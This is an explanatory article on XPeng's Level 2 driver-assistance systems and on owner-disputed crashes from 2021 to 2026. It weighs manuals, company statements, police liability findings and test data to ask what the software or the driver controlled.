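# XPeng driver-assistance crashes and safety record

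## What XPeng's driver assistance does and what it leaves to the driver

XPeng, a Chinese electric-car maker that began in 2015, writes its own driver-assistance software and sells mainly to middle-class buyers in China. It delivered 429,445 vehicles in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

XPeng's cars can hold a set speed, steer within a lane and, along a navigation route, change lanes by themselves. The driver remains responsible throughout. Since 2021, owners have reported crashes with these functions switched on and have disagreed with the company about the causes. Much of that disagreement is about which function was controlling what.

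### Level 2 and Level 3

XPeng's driver-assistance functions are Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. The system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver must watch the road and stay in control. Chinese rules call this combined driver assistance. Under the industry ministry's definition, reported in 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), the system only assists the driver, who must constantly watch traffic, and it does so only in the conditions its maker designed it for. According to the ministry, 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have such systems, and more than 30% have versions that follow a navigation route.

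At Level 3 the system does the watching too. Within set limits, such as a highway in good weather, the driver may look away and has to return only when the car asks. That changes what a missed hazard means. If a Level 3 car drives into a stopped truck without asking anyone to take over, the system has failed at its own task. If a Level 2 car does the same, the driver should have seen the truck, whether or not the car gave a warning. (The software may still have been defective. The level alone doesn't settle that.)

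The P7, the sedan that first carried XPeng's navigation-guided system, gave owners Level 2 assistance, but XPeng's early publicity blurred the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3. InsideEVs repeated a description of the P7 as China's first "L3 autonomy-ready" production car. NVIDIA, which supplied the chip, went further in *Beyond Horsepower*, saying the P7 had "level 3 automated driving features". In XPENG's published 2025 results, chief executive He Xiaopeng still spoke of bridging the gap from "L2+ assisted driving", which is not a level on the scale, to Level 4, at which a car needs no human driver within its operating area.

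### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) controls only the car's speed. It holds the speed the driver sets and slows to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead, which it detects with a forward camera and radar. According to the English owner's manual for the P7 (XPENG, 2023), the driver starts ACC by pushing the gear lever down once, at between 15 and 130 km/h on an open road, and picks one of five following distances. Pressing the brake or moving the lever up ends it. Pressing the accelerator raises the speed until the driver lets go, and the car then returns to the set speed.

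Among XPeng's pages of warnings, the most relevant to the crashes reported later is that ACC may not brake for a stationary vehicle or object, "especially when a preceding vehicle departs your lane" and leaves the obstacle in front. XPeng also tells owners that ACC will not respond to people, animals, bicycles, motorcycles or walls, and that it brakes less hard than either the driver or the emergency system can. XPeng calls ACC "a comfort function, not an anti-collision function". This edition dates from March 2023, after the P7 crashes of 2021 and 2022, so it is a good but not exact guide to those cars.

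### Lane Centering Control

Lane Centering Control (LCC) uses cameras to find the lane markings and steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane while ACC controls the speed. In the P7, pushing the lever down once starts ACC alone, and pushing it twice adds LCC. In the newer X9, a seven-seat van, one push starts both, according to the English manual for Thailand (XPENG, 2026).

Lane Centering Control (LCC) requires clear markings on both sides of the lane and the driver's hands on the wheel. X9 owners must pass an in-car safety exam before they can use it. If the driver lets go of the wheel for too long, the alerts escalate, and the assistance eventually becomes unavailable until the driver shifts into Park. Braking or pushing the lever up ends LCC, while pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed but leaves the car steering.

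XPeng's list of places and conditions unsuitable for LCC includes urban roads, junctions, roadworks, merging lanes, worn markings, sharp bends, rain, snow and fog. But the same chapter gives a speed limit for activating LCC on urban roads (below 100 km/h), so owners could reasonably be unsure whether XPeng intends it to be used there.

XPeng also warns more generally that the X9's radar and cameras do not recognize some objects, including traffic cones, warning triangles, large stones, slow or stationary road sweepers and what the translation calls a "rolling accident truck", apparently an overturned truck.

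### Navigation Guided Pilot

Navigation Guided Pilot (NGP) controls speed and steering along a navigation route. The driver sets a destination, waits for the instrument panel to show that NGP is available, and activates it. The car can then start lane changes on its own, whereas under LCC an assisted lane change starts only when the driver switches on the turn signal.

The first version, a public beta of January 2021, worked only on Chinese highways for which XPeng had high-precision maps. According to Electric Cars Report (2021), it could overtake, choose lanes, adjust to speed limits, take ramps on and off the highway and switch from one highway to another. XPeng said in a release carried by Collision Repair Mag that NGP could also avoid broken-down vehicles and keep clear of large trucks, and would warn drivers to resume control in bad weather or near accidents. The claim about broken-down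 vehicles is in tension with the P7 manual's warning about stationary vehicles.

Neither English manual has a chapter on NGP, though the X9's lists it among the functions that require the exam. TechNode's *XPENG targets 2027 European launch for advanced driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that XPeng plans to bring NGP to Europe only in 2027, which probably explains why the P7's manual has no such chapter. The closest published limits are in the X9 manual's chapter on assisted lane changes, which covers both LCC and NGP. XPeng writes there that the function cannot avoid the risk of a collision if another vehicle moves into the same lane at the same moment, and that it may switch off unexpectedly "for unknown reasons". The driver can cancel a lane change by turning the wheel, which temporarily gives them the steering, or by braking, which also ends lane centering.

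### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a safety function that runs in the background without the driver switching it on for each trip, whether or not any of the other functions are in use. It uses the same cameras and radar as they do, and brakes when a collision appears imminent and the driver has braked too little or not at all. XPeng states in both manuals that AEB is meant to reduce the force of a frontal crash and that drivers cannot count on it to prevent one. Pressing the accelerator can interrupt it.

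XPENG's automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a wider speed range on the X9 than on the P7. The P7 manual lists a range of 4 to 85 km/h for other vehicles and 4 to 65 km/h for pedestrians and two-wheelers, while adaptive cruise control (ACC) on the same car works up to 130 km/h. If a P7 driver using ACC at 110 km/h approaches a stopped truck, ACC might not brake for it, and the car would be going too fast for AEB to operate. Only the collision warning, which covers vehicles at speeds up to 150 km/h, would still apply. The X9's stated AEB range of roughly 0 to 150 km/h includes that speed, but AEB can still be limited by darkness, glare, or a target that appears suddenly or overlaps only partly with the front of the car.

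### From XPILOT to the second-generation VLA

XPeng has changed the name and technology of its driver assistance several times. XPILOT 3.0 ran the first highway NGP in 2021. In 2022 the company presented XNGP, which was meant to assist on all kinds of road, and began rolling it out in March 2023. From November 2023 XNGP worked in cities without high-definition maps, and in July 2024 XPeng lifted its restrictions on which cities and routes in China it could be used on. By then XPeng had moved to an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns to turn sensor input into driving decisions and replaces separate hand-built stages.

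XPeng's current system is VLA 2.0, its second-generation vision-language-action model, a type of AI model that turns what the cameras see into driving actions. XPeng began sending it to cars in March 2026 and gave it a large update in August. 王 (2026) writes in *小鹏给智驾加上“时间记忆”* that the update lets the model draw on the previous 30 seconds of road information and predict how a scene will develop over the next 6. XPeng also advertised a twentyfold gain in "comprehensive safety capability", which means little without a stated measure. The company uses the same technical base in robotaxis, which it is now allowed to test in Guangzhou with nobody in the driver's seat. But 王 notes that the functions in cars on sale are still combined driver assistance, and the driver has to keep watching the road.

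The name "second-generation VLA" covers more than one system. The full model went to the Ultra and Ultra SE versions in September 2026, while other cars began to receive a smaller "Lite" model distilled from it, according to 每日经济新闻's *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the general rollout to 22 September. At the end of November, XPeng announced a way to bring second-generation VLA models to cars with Nvidia's Orin-X chips, according to Sia's *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (2026). Anyone comparing two crashes from 2026 needs the trim level and software version as well as the model name.

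XPeng has also changed its sensors. The P7s in the 2021 and 2022 crashes had 14 cameras, 5 millimeter-wave radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, along with high-definition maps and an Nvidia Xavier computer. They had no lidar, which uses lasers to measure the shape and distance of objects directly. The windshield camera had three lenses and a range of up to 200 meters, according to TechInsights' *Summary* (2025). XPeng had already announced lidar for its next hardware, a 32-sensor design for city driving, according to Electric Cars Report (2020). It later shifted back toward cameras with a system it calls Hawkeye, introduced in the P7+ in November 2024. The June 2026 manual for the X9 lists cameras, millimeter-wave radar and ultrasonic sensors, but no lidar.

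The GX, which is involved in the 2026 disputes, is newer still, and XPeng's April 2026 annual report does not yet list it among the models on sale. The X9's sensor list is the closest guide to the GX, but only a rough one. A P7 crash from 2021 is weak evidence of how a GX behaves, and a good result for a GX does not show how the older cars still on the road perform.

### One highway trip

Suppose a driver joins a highway, sets a destination and turns on NGP at 120 km/h. The car approaches a slow truck, signals, changes lanes and passes it. The driver still keeps both hands on the wheel and checks the mirrors, because the system may not respond properly if another car moves into the same gap.

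A few kilometers later, the vehicle in front swerves out of the lane, revealing a road sweeper among cones. Road sweepers and cones are both on the X9's list of things its sensors do not recognize. The car may slow down, ask the driver to take over, or do nothing. XPeng instructs the driver to take over at once, without waiting for the request.

At 120 km/h the car covers 33 meters every second, and hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 meters per second squared, takes roughly 70 meters to stop it. If the sweeper had been in plain view from 200 meters, the driver would have had almost 4 seconds to notice it and start braking. If the swerving vehicle revealed it at 80 meters, the driver had about a third of a second, less than most people need to move a foot to the pedal. An attentive driver can gain some time by leaving a longer gap or noticing brake lights farther ahead, but waiting to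 see whether the car will react uses up that time.

Pressing the brake ends the assistance, but pressing the accelerator or turning the wheel can leave the system partly in control. After an interrupted lane change, LCC can resume steering once conditions allow. XPeng calls this shared control "co-driving", and it became a point of dispute in 2026.

### Four sources of knowledge about a crash

Most of what the public knows about these crashes comes from the cars' owners. They can describe the road, what they did and what they expected the car to do, but they usually can't know whether NGP was still active in the last second before the crash or whether the radar had detected the truck.

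XPeng's logs may record which function was on, which pedal the driver pressed, when a warning sounded and what the software had detected. But XPeng holds the logs, decides what to release and has an interest in what they show. Even taken together, the owner's and the company's accounts of a crash may settle little, as when a P7 hit a truck in September 2021. Pandaily's *Xpeng P7 Crashes into Rear of Truck* (2022) reports that the owner said NGP had misjudged the distance and that they had trusted it to slow down. XPeng replied that, on a preliminary reading of its data, vehicle detection, warnings and AEB had all worked normally. These statements could both be true if "normally" means "within the limits in the manual".

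Police determine traffic liability, meaning which road user broke the rules and caused the crash. This is separate from product liability, which concerns harm from a defect in the car. Because a Level 2 driver is legally in charge, officers can assign that driver full blame without examining the software. Their finding is good evidence of how road users behaved but very weak evidence of whether the system worked.

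Only an independent technical examination can establish whether the sensors registered the obstacle, how the software interpreted it and whether the driver had a realistic chance to respond. Investigators need the damaged car, the raw logs and the exact software version, and they must have no stake in the result. Track tests are a partial substitute. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, found in 2025 that XPeng's G9 avoided or softened a collision in almost all of its cruise-control scenarios. In separate Euro NCAP tests, the P7's emergency braking got good results against other vehicles but no points in head-on scenarios. These tests used known targets, in a market where XPeng does not yet offer NGP, so they cannot explain why a particular P7 in China hit a truck.

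## Crashes into slow or stationary vehicles

Between September 2021 and August 2022, three P7s with driver assistance switched on ran into vehicles that had stopped or were moving far more slowly. The third crash killed a man. All three P7 drivers said the car had failed to deal with the obstacle.

### The truck in Shandong, September 2021

On 22 September 2021, a P7 using NGP hit the back of a truck that was travelling at about 60 km/h on a highway in Shandong province. The P7's driver went to hospital with a concussion, according to TechNode.

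The AI Incident Database's *XPeng P7 Crashed into Truck in Shangdong While on Automatic Navigation Assisted* dates the crash to 23 September 2022, but the year is wrong. Pandaily described the crash as a 2021 event when it covered the Hunan collision in spring 2022. The day probably comes from Pandaily's *Xpeng P7 Crashes into Rear of Truck While Using NGP Automatic Navigation* (2022), which reports that the news spread online on 23 September. The database's copy of that article carries the year 2022.

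XPeng's first reply, that its functions had worked normally, was preliminary. Its second was firmer. In Pandaily's *Xpeng Responds to Recent Accident, Says the NGP Functioning Normally*, the company says that NGP had identified the vehicle ahead and controlled the car normally, and that before the impact the car vibrated the seat belt, gave a warning and triggered AEB. XPeng added that the owner had accepted the police document on traffic liability and the analysis of the driving data, and had withdrawn the complaint. It also conceded that its customer service had come across as inhumane. (Staff had told the injured driver to call the police and photograph the scene.)

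The withdrawal ended the dispute without explaining the crash. Slowing to 60 km/h takes much less distance than stopping, so braking in time would have been easy if NGP had identified the truck early. Either NGP identified the truck late, it braked too weakly, or the driver did something that interrupted it. XPeng's replies, as Pandaily reported them, include no times or distances that would show which of these happened.

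The AEB claim is also hard to check because the reports give no speed for the P7 from either the owner or XPeng. Pandaily describes the car as driving "at high speed". If the 85 km/h limit in the 2023 manual already applied in 2021, the car was going no faster than that when AEB triggered.

### The overturned car in Hunan, March 2022

The second P7 hit an overturned car lying across the road near Yueyang, in Hunan province. XPeng's open letter, summarized in Pandaily's *XPeng Responds to Hunan Car Crash Involving Automatic Driving Functions*, dates the collision to 13 March. Chinese media did not report it until April 2022, which is probably why Sixth Tone's *Fatal Car Crash Sparks Safety Concerns Over Autonomous Driving* (2022) places the crash in April. Nobody was hurt, but both vehicles were badly damaged.

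*Xiaopeng P7 on Auto-Assisted Driving Collides With Rollover Accident Vehicle in China* (Chua, 2022) identifies the driver only as Mr. Deng. He had been using ACC and LCC for more than 10 kilometers. He called the road a national highway, while XPeng called it an expressway in its letter, as translated by Pandaily. Deng said that the car gave no alarm and did not slow down, and that it did not respond when he saw the obstacle and braked hard.

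The claim that Deng pressed the brake pedal and nothing happened is the most serious one, and it has little to do with driver assistance, because the brakes should work whatever the assistance software is doing. If the claim is true, the car had a brake fault, which would be a worse problem than a missed obstacle. Pedal data would settle the matter, but neither Pandaily nor Chua reports any.

According to Pandaily, dashcam video showed the P7 speeding up just before the impact. ACC could have caused this, since it speeds up when the car is below its set speed and it detects nothing ahead. The driver could also have pressed the accelerator, either by mistake or on purpose.

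XPeng concluded that Deng had failed to watch the road and take over in time, and said that the local traffic police agreed. Sixth Tone attributes the same view directly to the police. This finding does not explain why the P7 gave no warning, if it gave none, or what happened when Deng braked.

### The fatal crash in Ningbo, August 2022

On the afternoon of 10 August 2022, a P7 hit a broken-down car on the elevated Airport Road in Ningbo, a port city south of Shanghai. 金, 周 and 陈, reporters for the Shanghai news site Kankan News, give the fullest account. The driver said he had LCC on and had set the speed to 80 km/h, the limit on that road. He said he was distracted and did not notice the stopped car, and that the P7 neither warned him nor slowed down.

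The man killed was the driver of the broken-down car, and he was standing outside it. 金 and colleagues and Sixth Tone identify him as that car's driver, and XPeng's confirmation, reported in Global Times' *Multiple fatal accidents raise concern over automatic driving loopholes* (2022), describes a person who was checking the car. According to 金 and colleagues, he was at its rear, putting out cones. That fits with KrASIA's *Who takes the blame in an autonomous vehicle accident?* (2022), which reports that there was no warning triangle behind the car and that the P7's driver had only minor abrasions. Other accounts differ. Wu, in *XPeng crash revives autonomous driving concerns*, writes of "a passenger", and TechNode of a man killed "in an Xpeng vehicle accident", which could suggest somebody in the P7.

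Sources disagree about where the car had stopped, which matters more for judging the system. A forum post titled *$XPEV Driver Assist Doesn't See Man or Car* places it in the emergency lane, but 金 and colleagues, who describe the video, place it in a traffic lane, and Sixth Tone says it was in the P7's own lane. The two news reports are better evidence than the forum post.

But 金 and colleagues also describe the P7 as suddenly changing lanes before it hit the car, and Wu writes that it "went off course" with LCC on. If so, the stopped car may not have been in the P7's path until the last moment, and the software would have had no reason to brake for it earlier. LCC should not have changed lanes unless the driver signaled, but a distracted driver can pull the wheel. Steering data would show whether LCC or the driver turned the car. From January 2022, China required newly built passenger cars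 to carry an event data recorder, which stores data from just before, during and after a crash, but none of the reports gives this P7's build date.

XPeng expressed condolences, sent staff to the scene and promised to cooperate. It did not blame the driver this time, though it had in Hunan. A customer-service agent told 金 and colleagues that the police had impounded the car, so XPeng could not analyze it further. The agent also said that LCC had passed strict tests and that XPeng would not have released it with a defect, but these general assurances are not evidence of how the system performed in this crash.

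Police in Fenghua, the district responsible for the road, opened a case and said they could not yet confirm whether LCC had played a part. Several commentators, including KrASIA, predicted that the driver would bear most or all of the blame. KrASIA cited the Chinese rule that the rear vehicle is responsible in a rear-end collision. No final police finding or court judgment seems to have become public since.

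### Why a car can miss a stopped vehicle

Radar measures how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. When a car drives at 100 km/h, the gap closes at 100 km/h whether the object ahead is a stopped truck, a road sign, a guardrail or a bridge. Conventional car radar is also poor at measuring height, so the signal from a bridge overhead can look much like the signal from a truck stopped on the road. A car that braked for every such echo would keep slowing down for nothing, a fault known as phantom braking. KrASIA describes the usual remedy, static clutter filtering, in which the software discards echoes from stationary objects, which can include broken-down cars.

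The filter explains why ACC can follow a car smoothly to a halt but miss one that was already parked. The radar can keep tracking a stopped car only if it first detected the car moving.

Zhang Xiang, an auto analyst whom 金 and colleagues interviewed, went further and said that a car with millimeter-wave radar but no lidar cannot recognize stationary obstacles. This is too strong, because the radar does receive an echo from a stationary vehicle, and a camera can confirm the source. Wu mentions another theory, that the radars work less well when the closing speed exceeds 50 km/h, but cites no test to support it.

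The camera is meant to identify the object, using software trained on examples. Most vehicles in those examples are upright, with their lights and license plate visible. An overturned car shows its roof or underside instead. A person standing behind a car covers part of its outline, which is one of the theories Wu reports about the Ningbo crash. For the Shandong crash, Pandaily cites experts who suspected the truck's shape was a factor. It was a flatbed with an empty section sticking out at the back, so the software may have judged its rear end to be farther away than it was.

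The software then has to reconcile the data from the two sensors. If the camera detection is uncertain and the filter has already discarded the radar echo, the safe way to avoid phantom braking is to wait for more images, but at 100 km/h the car travels 14 meters every half-second.

AEB uses the same sensors as ACC, so it may also miss an obstacle that ACC has missed. The driver in the Ningbo crash said the P7 was travelling at 80 km/h. That is just under the 85 km/h upper limit for AEB in the later manual, so speed alone probably doesn't explain why AEB failed to act.

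Radar filtering is a poor explanation for the Shandong crash, because the truck was moving at 60 km/h, which distinguished it from signs and guardrails. Radar filtering and the camera could each have contributed to the crashes in Hunan and Ningbo, but XPeng has published no detection logs that would connect either cause to either crash.

### Stopping distances

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 100 km/h (27.8 meters per second), that is 64 meters with hard braking at 6 m/s² and 129 meters with gentler braking at 3 m/s², which is closer to what a comfort function might do. These distances are calculated, not measured from any of the crashes. For a moving obstacle, the calculation uses the difference between the two vehicles' speeds.

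| Situation | Distance needed at 6 m/s² | Distance needed at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, vehicle ahead stopped | 64 m | 129 m |
| 80 km/h, vehicle ahead stopped | 41 m | 82 m |
| 100 km/h, truck ahead at a steady 60 km/h | 10 m | 21 m |

These figures leave out reaction time. One second of delay adds 28 meters at 100 km/h with a stopped vehicle ahead.

Suppose the software recognizes a stopped car 100 meters away and brakes at once. At 6 m/s² the car stops with 36 meters to spare. At 3 m/s² it hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h. So a system can detect the obstacle, warn the driver and brake, all as designed, and still crash. This may be what XPeng meant by "functioning normally" in Shandong, but the last row of the table makes that defense harder to accept. Even gentle braking would have needed only about 20 meters if the P7 was doing 100 km/h. (Pandaily does not give its speed. At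 120 km/h the figure would be 46 meters.)

### Tests with stopped vehicles and roadworks

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-information platform backed by ByteDance, closed a highway and drove 36 models with their driver assistance on through staged hazards, usually with other traffic alongside. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* describes six scenarios, four of them built around stationary obstacles:

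- A leading vehicle swerves away and reveals a stopped car.
- Roadworks block the lane at short notice.
- Roadworks force a merge at night, with a parked truck sticking out into the open lane.
- An unlit car stands across two lanes at night.

The other two were an aggressive merge from a ramp and a boar running across the road.

Dongchedi tested two XPeng models. According to TeslaMagz, the G6, an SUV with lidar, passed three of six scenarios, and the P7+, a sedan that relies on cameras, passed none of four. Visor gives the same score for the P7+, but both sites list the same mistranslated car names, so they almost certainly copied one chart. TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) broadly agrees, placing the P7+ among the least reliable models.

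TeslaMagz also prints a table of results by scenario, but it contradicts the site's own totals for Tesla, so it isn't reliable evidence of which hazards the XPengs failed to handle. The totals still give a partial answer. Electrek reports that only Tesla's Model X avoided the boar, so the G6 failed that scenario. The G6's three passes must therefore include at least two of the stationary-obstacle scenarios, and its three failures must include at least one. The P7+ attempted four of the six scenarios, so at least two of its failures involved stationary obstacles. These failures weren't necessarily collisions, since TeslaMagz says a car also failed if it braked too hard or needed the driver's help.

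These results are enough to show that the weakness persisted in mid-2025, in XPengs newer than the P7s that crashed. Other manufacturers' cars had it too. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that 15 models passed none of the highway scenarios and that only 47% of cars got safely past the night roadworks with the truck. The average pass rate across the highway scenarios and a later set of city scenarios was 35.74%.

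The results are much weaker as a ranking. Each car had one attempt per scenario, and a car that passes 36% of the time would fail four in a row about one time in six. By that rough measure, an average car could have got the P7+'s result by chance. Dongchedi also dropped some cars from the harder scenarios and kept only the best performer of each brand, so the totals do not cover the same tasks. Critics whom Luo cites complained of poorly controlled conditions and alleged that testers had interfered with some runs or blocked sensors. Dongchedi answered that all the cars ran under standardized conditions and that the results applied only to the scenarios it had staged.

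The G6's better score is not clearly due to lidar. Two Teslas that use only cameras each passed five of six scenarios, while a Leapmotor with lidar drove straight into the back of a truck at night. KrASIA wrote in 2022 that with lidar, recognizing stationary objects was "no longer an issue". Lidar can measure an obstacle better, but the software still has to act on that measurement.

XPeng's G9 did better in Euro NCAP's track tests, which use standard targets. Dongchedi's hazards included darkness, irregular obstacles and neighboring cars that blocked the way out, which probably explains some of the gap.

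Speed may account for more of it. Dongchedi's city test put 26 cars through nine scenarios in daylight and at generally low speeds. Every car, including the P7+, avoided a broken-down vehicle with a warning triangle behind it, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*. In another scenario, the P7+ was one of 11 cars that hit child-sized dummies running out from behind scooters, so it did not avoid every obstacle even in low-speed testing.

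GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) describes a later, larger program in which the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute put more than 40 models through thousands of tests, including one with a disappearing lead car. The institute found that the technology had improved significantly overall, but the report has no scores for individual brands, so it doesn't show whether XPeng's technology improved.

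The only evidence so far for XPeng's second-generation VLA is an anecdote. In March 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that an owner's car, with NGP on, slowed and began steering around what turned out to be four children lying side by side in the lane. The owner took over when his front-seat passenger warned him, so a person in the car had also noticed the danger. If the report is accurate, the car responded to a low, still and very unusual obstacle of a kind that earlier systems tended to miss. Only repeated tests could show how often it would do so again.

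## Disputed NGP crashes in 2026: lane changes, braking and the return of control

In 2026, an X9 and a GX braked to a stop or close to it in moving traffic, and each was hit by the vehicle behind. NGP had been on in both cars seconds earlier. Their owners complained about the braking, whereas the P7 drivers of 2021 and 2022 had complained that their cars did not slow down. The owners and XPeng agree on the outline of each crash but disagree about what the driver and the system were each controlling at the end.

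### What co-driving changes

In co-driving, the driver takes over either the steering or the speed, and the system keeps the other. According to XPeng's safety guide, quoted in The Paper's *车主称智驾退出后无法提速致车辆被追尾* (2026), a light press on the accelerator starts "longitudinal co-driving", in which the driver controls the speed while the system steers and "will not actively slow" the car; a light press on the brake ends both co-driving and the assistance.

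Turning the wheel has roughly the opposite effect to pressing the accelerator. In its account of the X9 crash, XPeng describes a push on the wheel as starting co-driving, in which the car still controls its speed. It is less clear how much control the driver gets over the steering. Euro NCAP found that the system in the European G9 balances the driver's steering against its own lane guidance.

Only the brake pedal returns both steering and speed, and it is the wrong pedal for someone about to be hit from behind.

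XPeng gave "co-driving" a second meaning in November 2026, when it announced "Turing AI co-driving". With this feature, the assistance system stays on while a person drives and helps with accelerating, braking and steering, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏“图灵AI共驾”将推VLA自适应减速功能* (2026). The first function, which XPeng plans to send to the first cars in December, adjusts how strongly the car slows through energy recovery. After that release, "the car was co-driving" could describe a car whose driver never switched on NGP.

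### The X9 in Shanghai, 24 July 2026

*“智驾系统”自主变道 高速公路上遭遇追尾* (Xinmin Evening News, 2026) describes the crash of a Mr. Tang, who was driving his X9 on Shanghai's outer ring expressway with NGP on. Tang said he was doing 50 to 60 km/h, with both hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road. NGP began moving the car from the second lane into the emptier first lane on the left. The vehicle ahead in the second lane stopped suddenly, the X9 stopped too, and a large truck coming up in the first lane hit it from behind. Nobody was seriously injured, but repairs to the X9 were estimated at more than 100,000 yuan, a quarter of what Tang had paid for it.

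XPeng gave the newspaper this timeline:

| Time | XPeng's account |
|---|---|
| 11:50:33 | The system judges the traffic ahead to be slow and decides to change lanes to the left. |
| 11:50:35 | The vehicle ahead brakes hard, and the X9 slows with it. |
| 11:50:36 | About 55% of the way through the lane change, the driver pushes the wheel to the left. The car enters co-driving. |
| 11:50:37 | The system finds the X9 close to the back of the truck ahead, with a risk of scraping it, and slows to a standstill. |
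| 11:50:38 | The driver stops pushing the wheel and presses the accelerator. The X9 starts to move, and the truck behind hits it. |
| 11:50:41 | The driver presses the brake, and the X9 stops completely. |

Tang's dashcam also shows the impact at 11:50:38, when the X9 was not yet fully in the left lane. The main dispute is over braking. Tang said he braked as soon as the vehicle ahead slowed, and that NGP braked as well. XPeng's timeline shows no press of the brake pedal until three seconds after the impact.

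Each side's account creates a problem for that side. If Tang did brake at about 11:50:35, XPeng's guide implies that he ended the assistance and so stopped the car across two lanes himself. If he didn't, the software stopped it there while he was steering.

XPeng concluded that Tang had misjudged his takeover of the steering and speed. His use of the accelerator is weak evidence for that. The X9 was already stopped in the truck's path when he pressed it, within about a second of the impact, and a car starting from rest covers only a meter or two in its first second. Turning the wheel to the left may have mattered more, but XPeng has not said how far that moved the car.

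Starting the lane change and stopping partway through it look like the two most important decisions. None of the reports gives the speed of the truck behind. If the truck was traveling at 80 km/h, it was about 44 meters from the point of impact at 11:50:36, when the X9 was already more than halfway through its lane change. The truck would have needed 49 meters to stop under firm braking of 5 m/s², plus the distance it covered before its driver reacted.

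It is unclear what the X9 had detected behind it, both at 11:50:33 and when it braked to a stop. XPeng told Tang that the left lane was clear when NGP selected it, but has given no distance or closing speed for the truck behind. The company's timeline also does not show whether the software compared the risk from behind with the risk of scraping the truck in front.

Tang also objected that he had too little time to judge the situation, take over and get out of the way. The crash came five seconds after NGP's decision and only about one second after the standstill. Xinmin Evening News points out that China's new standard for Level 3 cars requires that drivers get at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request, while Level 2 has no comparable rule. The comparison is a little unfair, since a Level 2 driver should be watching throughout and can cancel a lane change at the start. But it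 is hard to see what even an attentive driver could have done after 11:50:37.

The traffic police in Pudong held Tang fully liable under a rule that a vehicle changing lanes must not affect the normal movement of vehicles in the lane it is entering. XPeng gave Tang the car's data after the newspaper intervened, though he still had questions about it in September. 新刊财经's *小鹏X9智驾自主变道遭追尾车主全责，“人机”之间又当如何划定责任？* (2026) reports that no independent technical examination had found a defect in the car, and cautions against judging XPeng's whole system by one crash.

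### The GX, 6 October 2026

The second owner, a Mr. Hong, had owned his GX for about 40 days. He complained to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that NGP had quit without warning, that the car had gone on braking, and that pressing the accelerator for a second or two had done nothing. The dashcam video he supplied shows the car's speed and has indicators for NGP and the accelerator:

| Time | Speed | What the video shows |
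|---|---|---|
| 17:27:12 | 52 km/h | NGP is on, and the GX is keeping a safe distance. |
| 17:27:14 | not given | A white car on the left moves in front without signaling. |
| 17:27:16 | 47 km/h | The white car brakes, and the GX slows. |
| 17:27:17 | 34 km/h | The GX keeps braking. |
| 17:27:18 | 20, then 8 km/h | The NGP indicator goes out. The white car has pulled away, and the accelerator indicator comes on. |
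| 17:27:19 | 1 km/h | The accelerator indicator is still on. A black car then hits the GX from behind. |

The GX slowed by 14 km/h between 17:27:17 and 17:27:18 and by 19 km/h over the next second, decelerations of about 3.9 and 5.3 m/s². The timestamps are coarse, but even if the 19 km/h drop took nearly two seconds, the car was still braking at more than 2.5 m/s² with the accelerator pressed. The video therefore supports the central part of Hong's complaint, but it doesn't show how far he pressed the pedal or which function was applying the brakes.

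Police held the driver of the black car fully liable. Hong still wanted an explanation because he thought the crash was avoidable and feared it could happen again. His GX's frame was damaged, and the repair estimate was 37,000 yuan.

The dealer told him the system had detected a collision risk and applied emergency braking, but gave him no data. XPeng told The Paper that the car had entered co-driving while it was braking, that the system responds to braking requests first, and that the assistance still controls speed during co-driving. The company said the user manual describes all this and the crash had nothing to do with the quality of the function.

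### Does braking take priority over the accelerator?

XPeng's reply conflicts with its own guide. Under the guide, the system keeps control of speed if the driver has taken over the steering, but if the driver presses the accelerator, as Hong did, the driver controls speed and the system does not actively slow the car. Hong made the same point to The Paper. He also argued that co-driving could not apply at all once the screen had displayed a message that NGP was off and that he should take over.

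The two statements can both be true if "actively slow" is read narrowly. It might mean that the system will not start braking after the driver presses the accelerator, but that braking already under way continues until the software ends it. XPeng's remark that co-driving began during the braking supports this reading. If so, the guide omits an exception that applies in the kind of emergency where a driver most needs to know about it.

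The dealer's explanation suggests instead that automatic emergency braking (AEB) had taken over from NGP. That would account for the indicator going out and the braking getting harder. But on the P7 and X9, pressing the accelerator can interrupt AEB. The GX may behave differently, or Hong may not have pressed hard enough.

There is good reason for a car's braking to override the accelerator when an obstacle is ahead, because a startled driver can press the wrong pedal and speed up into it. That reason no longer applies once the obstacle has gone. In Hong's video, the white car was already pulling away when he pressed the accelerator, so it still needs to be explained why the braking continued for about a second after the danger had passed.

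According to XPeng's timeline, Tang's press on the accelerator in July got the X9 moving about a second after the system had stopped it for an obstacle. Hong's press on the GX's accelerator in October had no visible effect. The cars may have responded differently because of the model, the software version, or the fact that the X9 had finished braking and the GX had not.

The guide's workaround is to tap the brake and then accelerate. Hong objected that he urgently needed power and that braking first would have added to the risk. He is right that the extra step would have used up some of the very little time he had.

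The car's log would probably settle the dispute by showing how far Hong pressed the pedal, which function requested the braking, and when that request ended. XPeng staff said he would have to apply for the data through a dealer. The two sides had not reached an agreement when The Paper published its report on 6 November.

### Traffic liability and product liability

In both crashes an XPeng slowed sharply and another vehicle hit it from behind. The police held the X9's driver at fault because the X9 was changing lanes, but in the GX crash they blamed the driver behind because the GX was in its own lane. Neither finding required anyone to examine the software. If a defect had made the GX brake for no reason, the police could still have blamed the driver behind for failing to stop. If NGP had changed lanes recklessly, they could still have blamed Tang, who was legally the driver.

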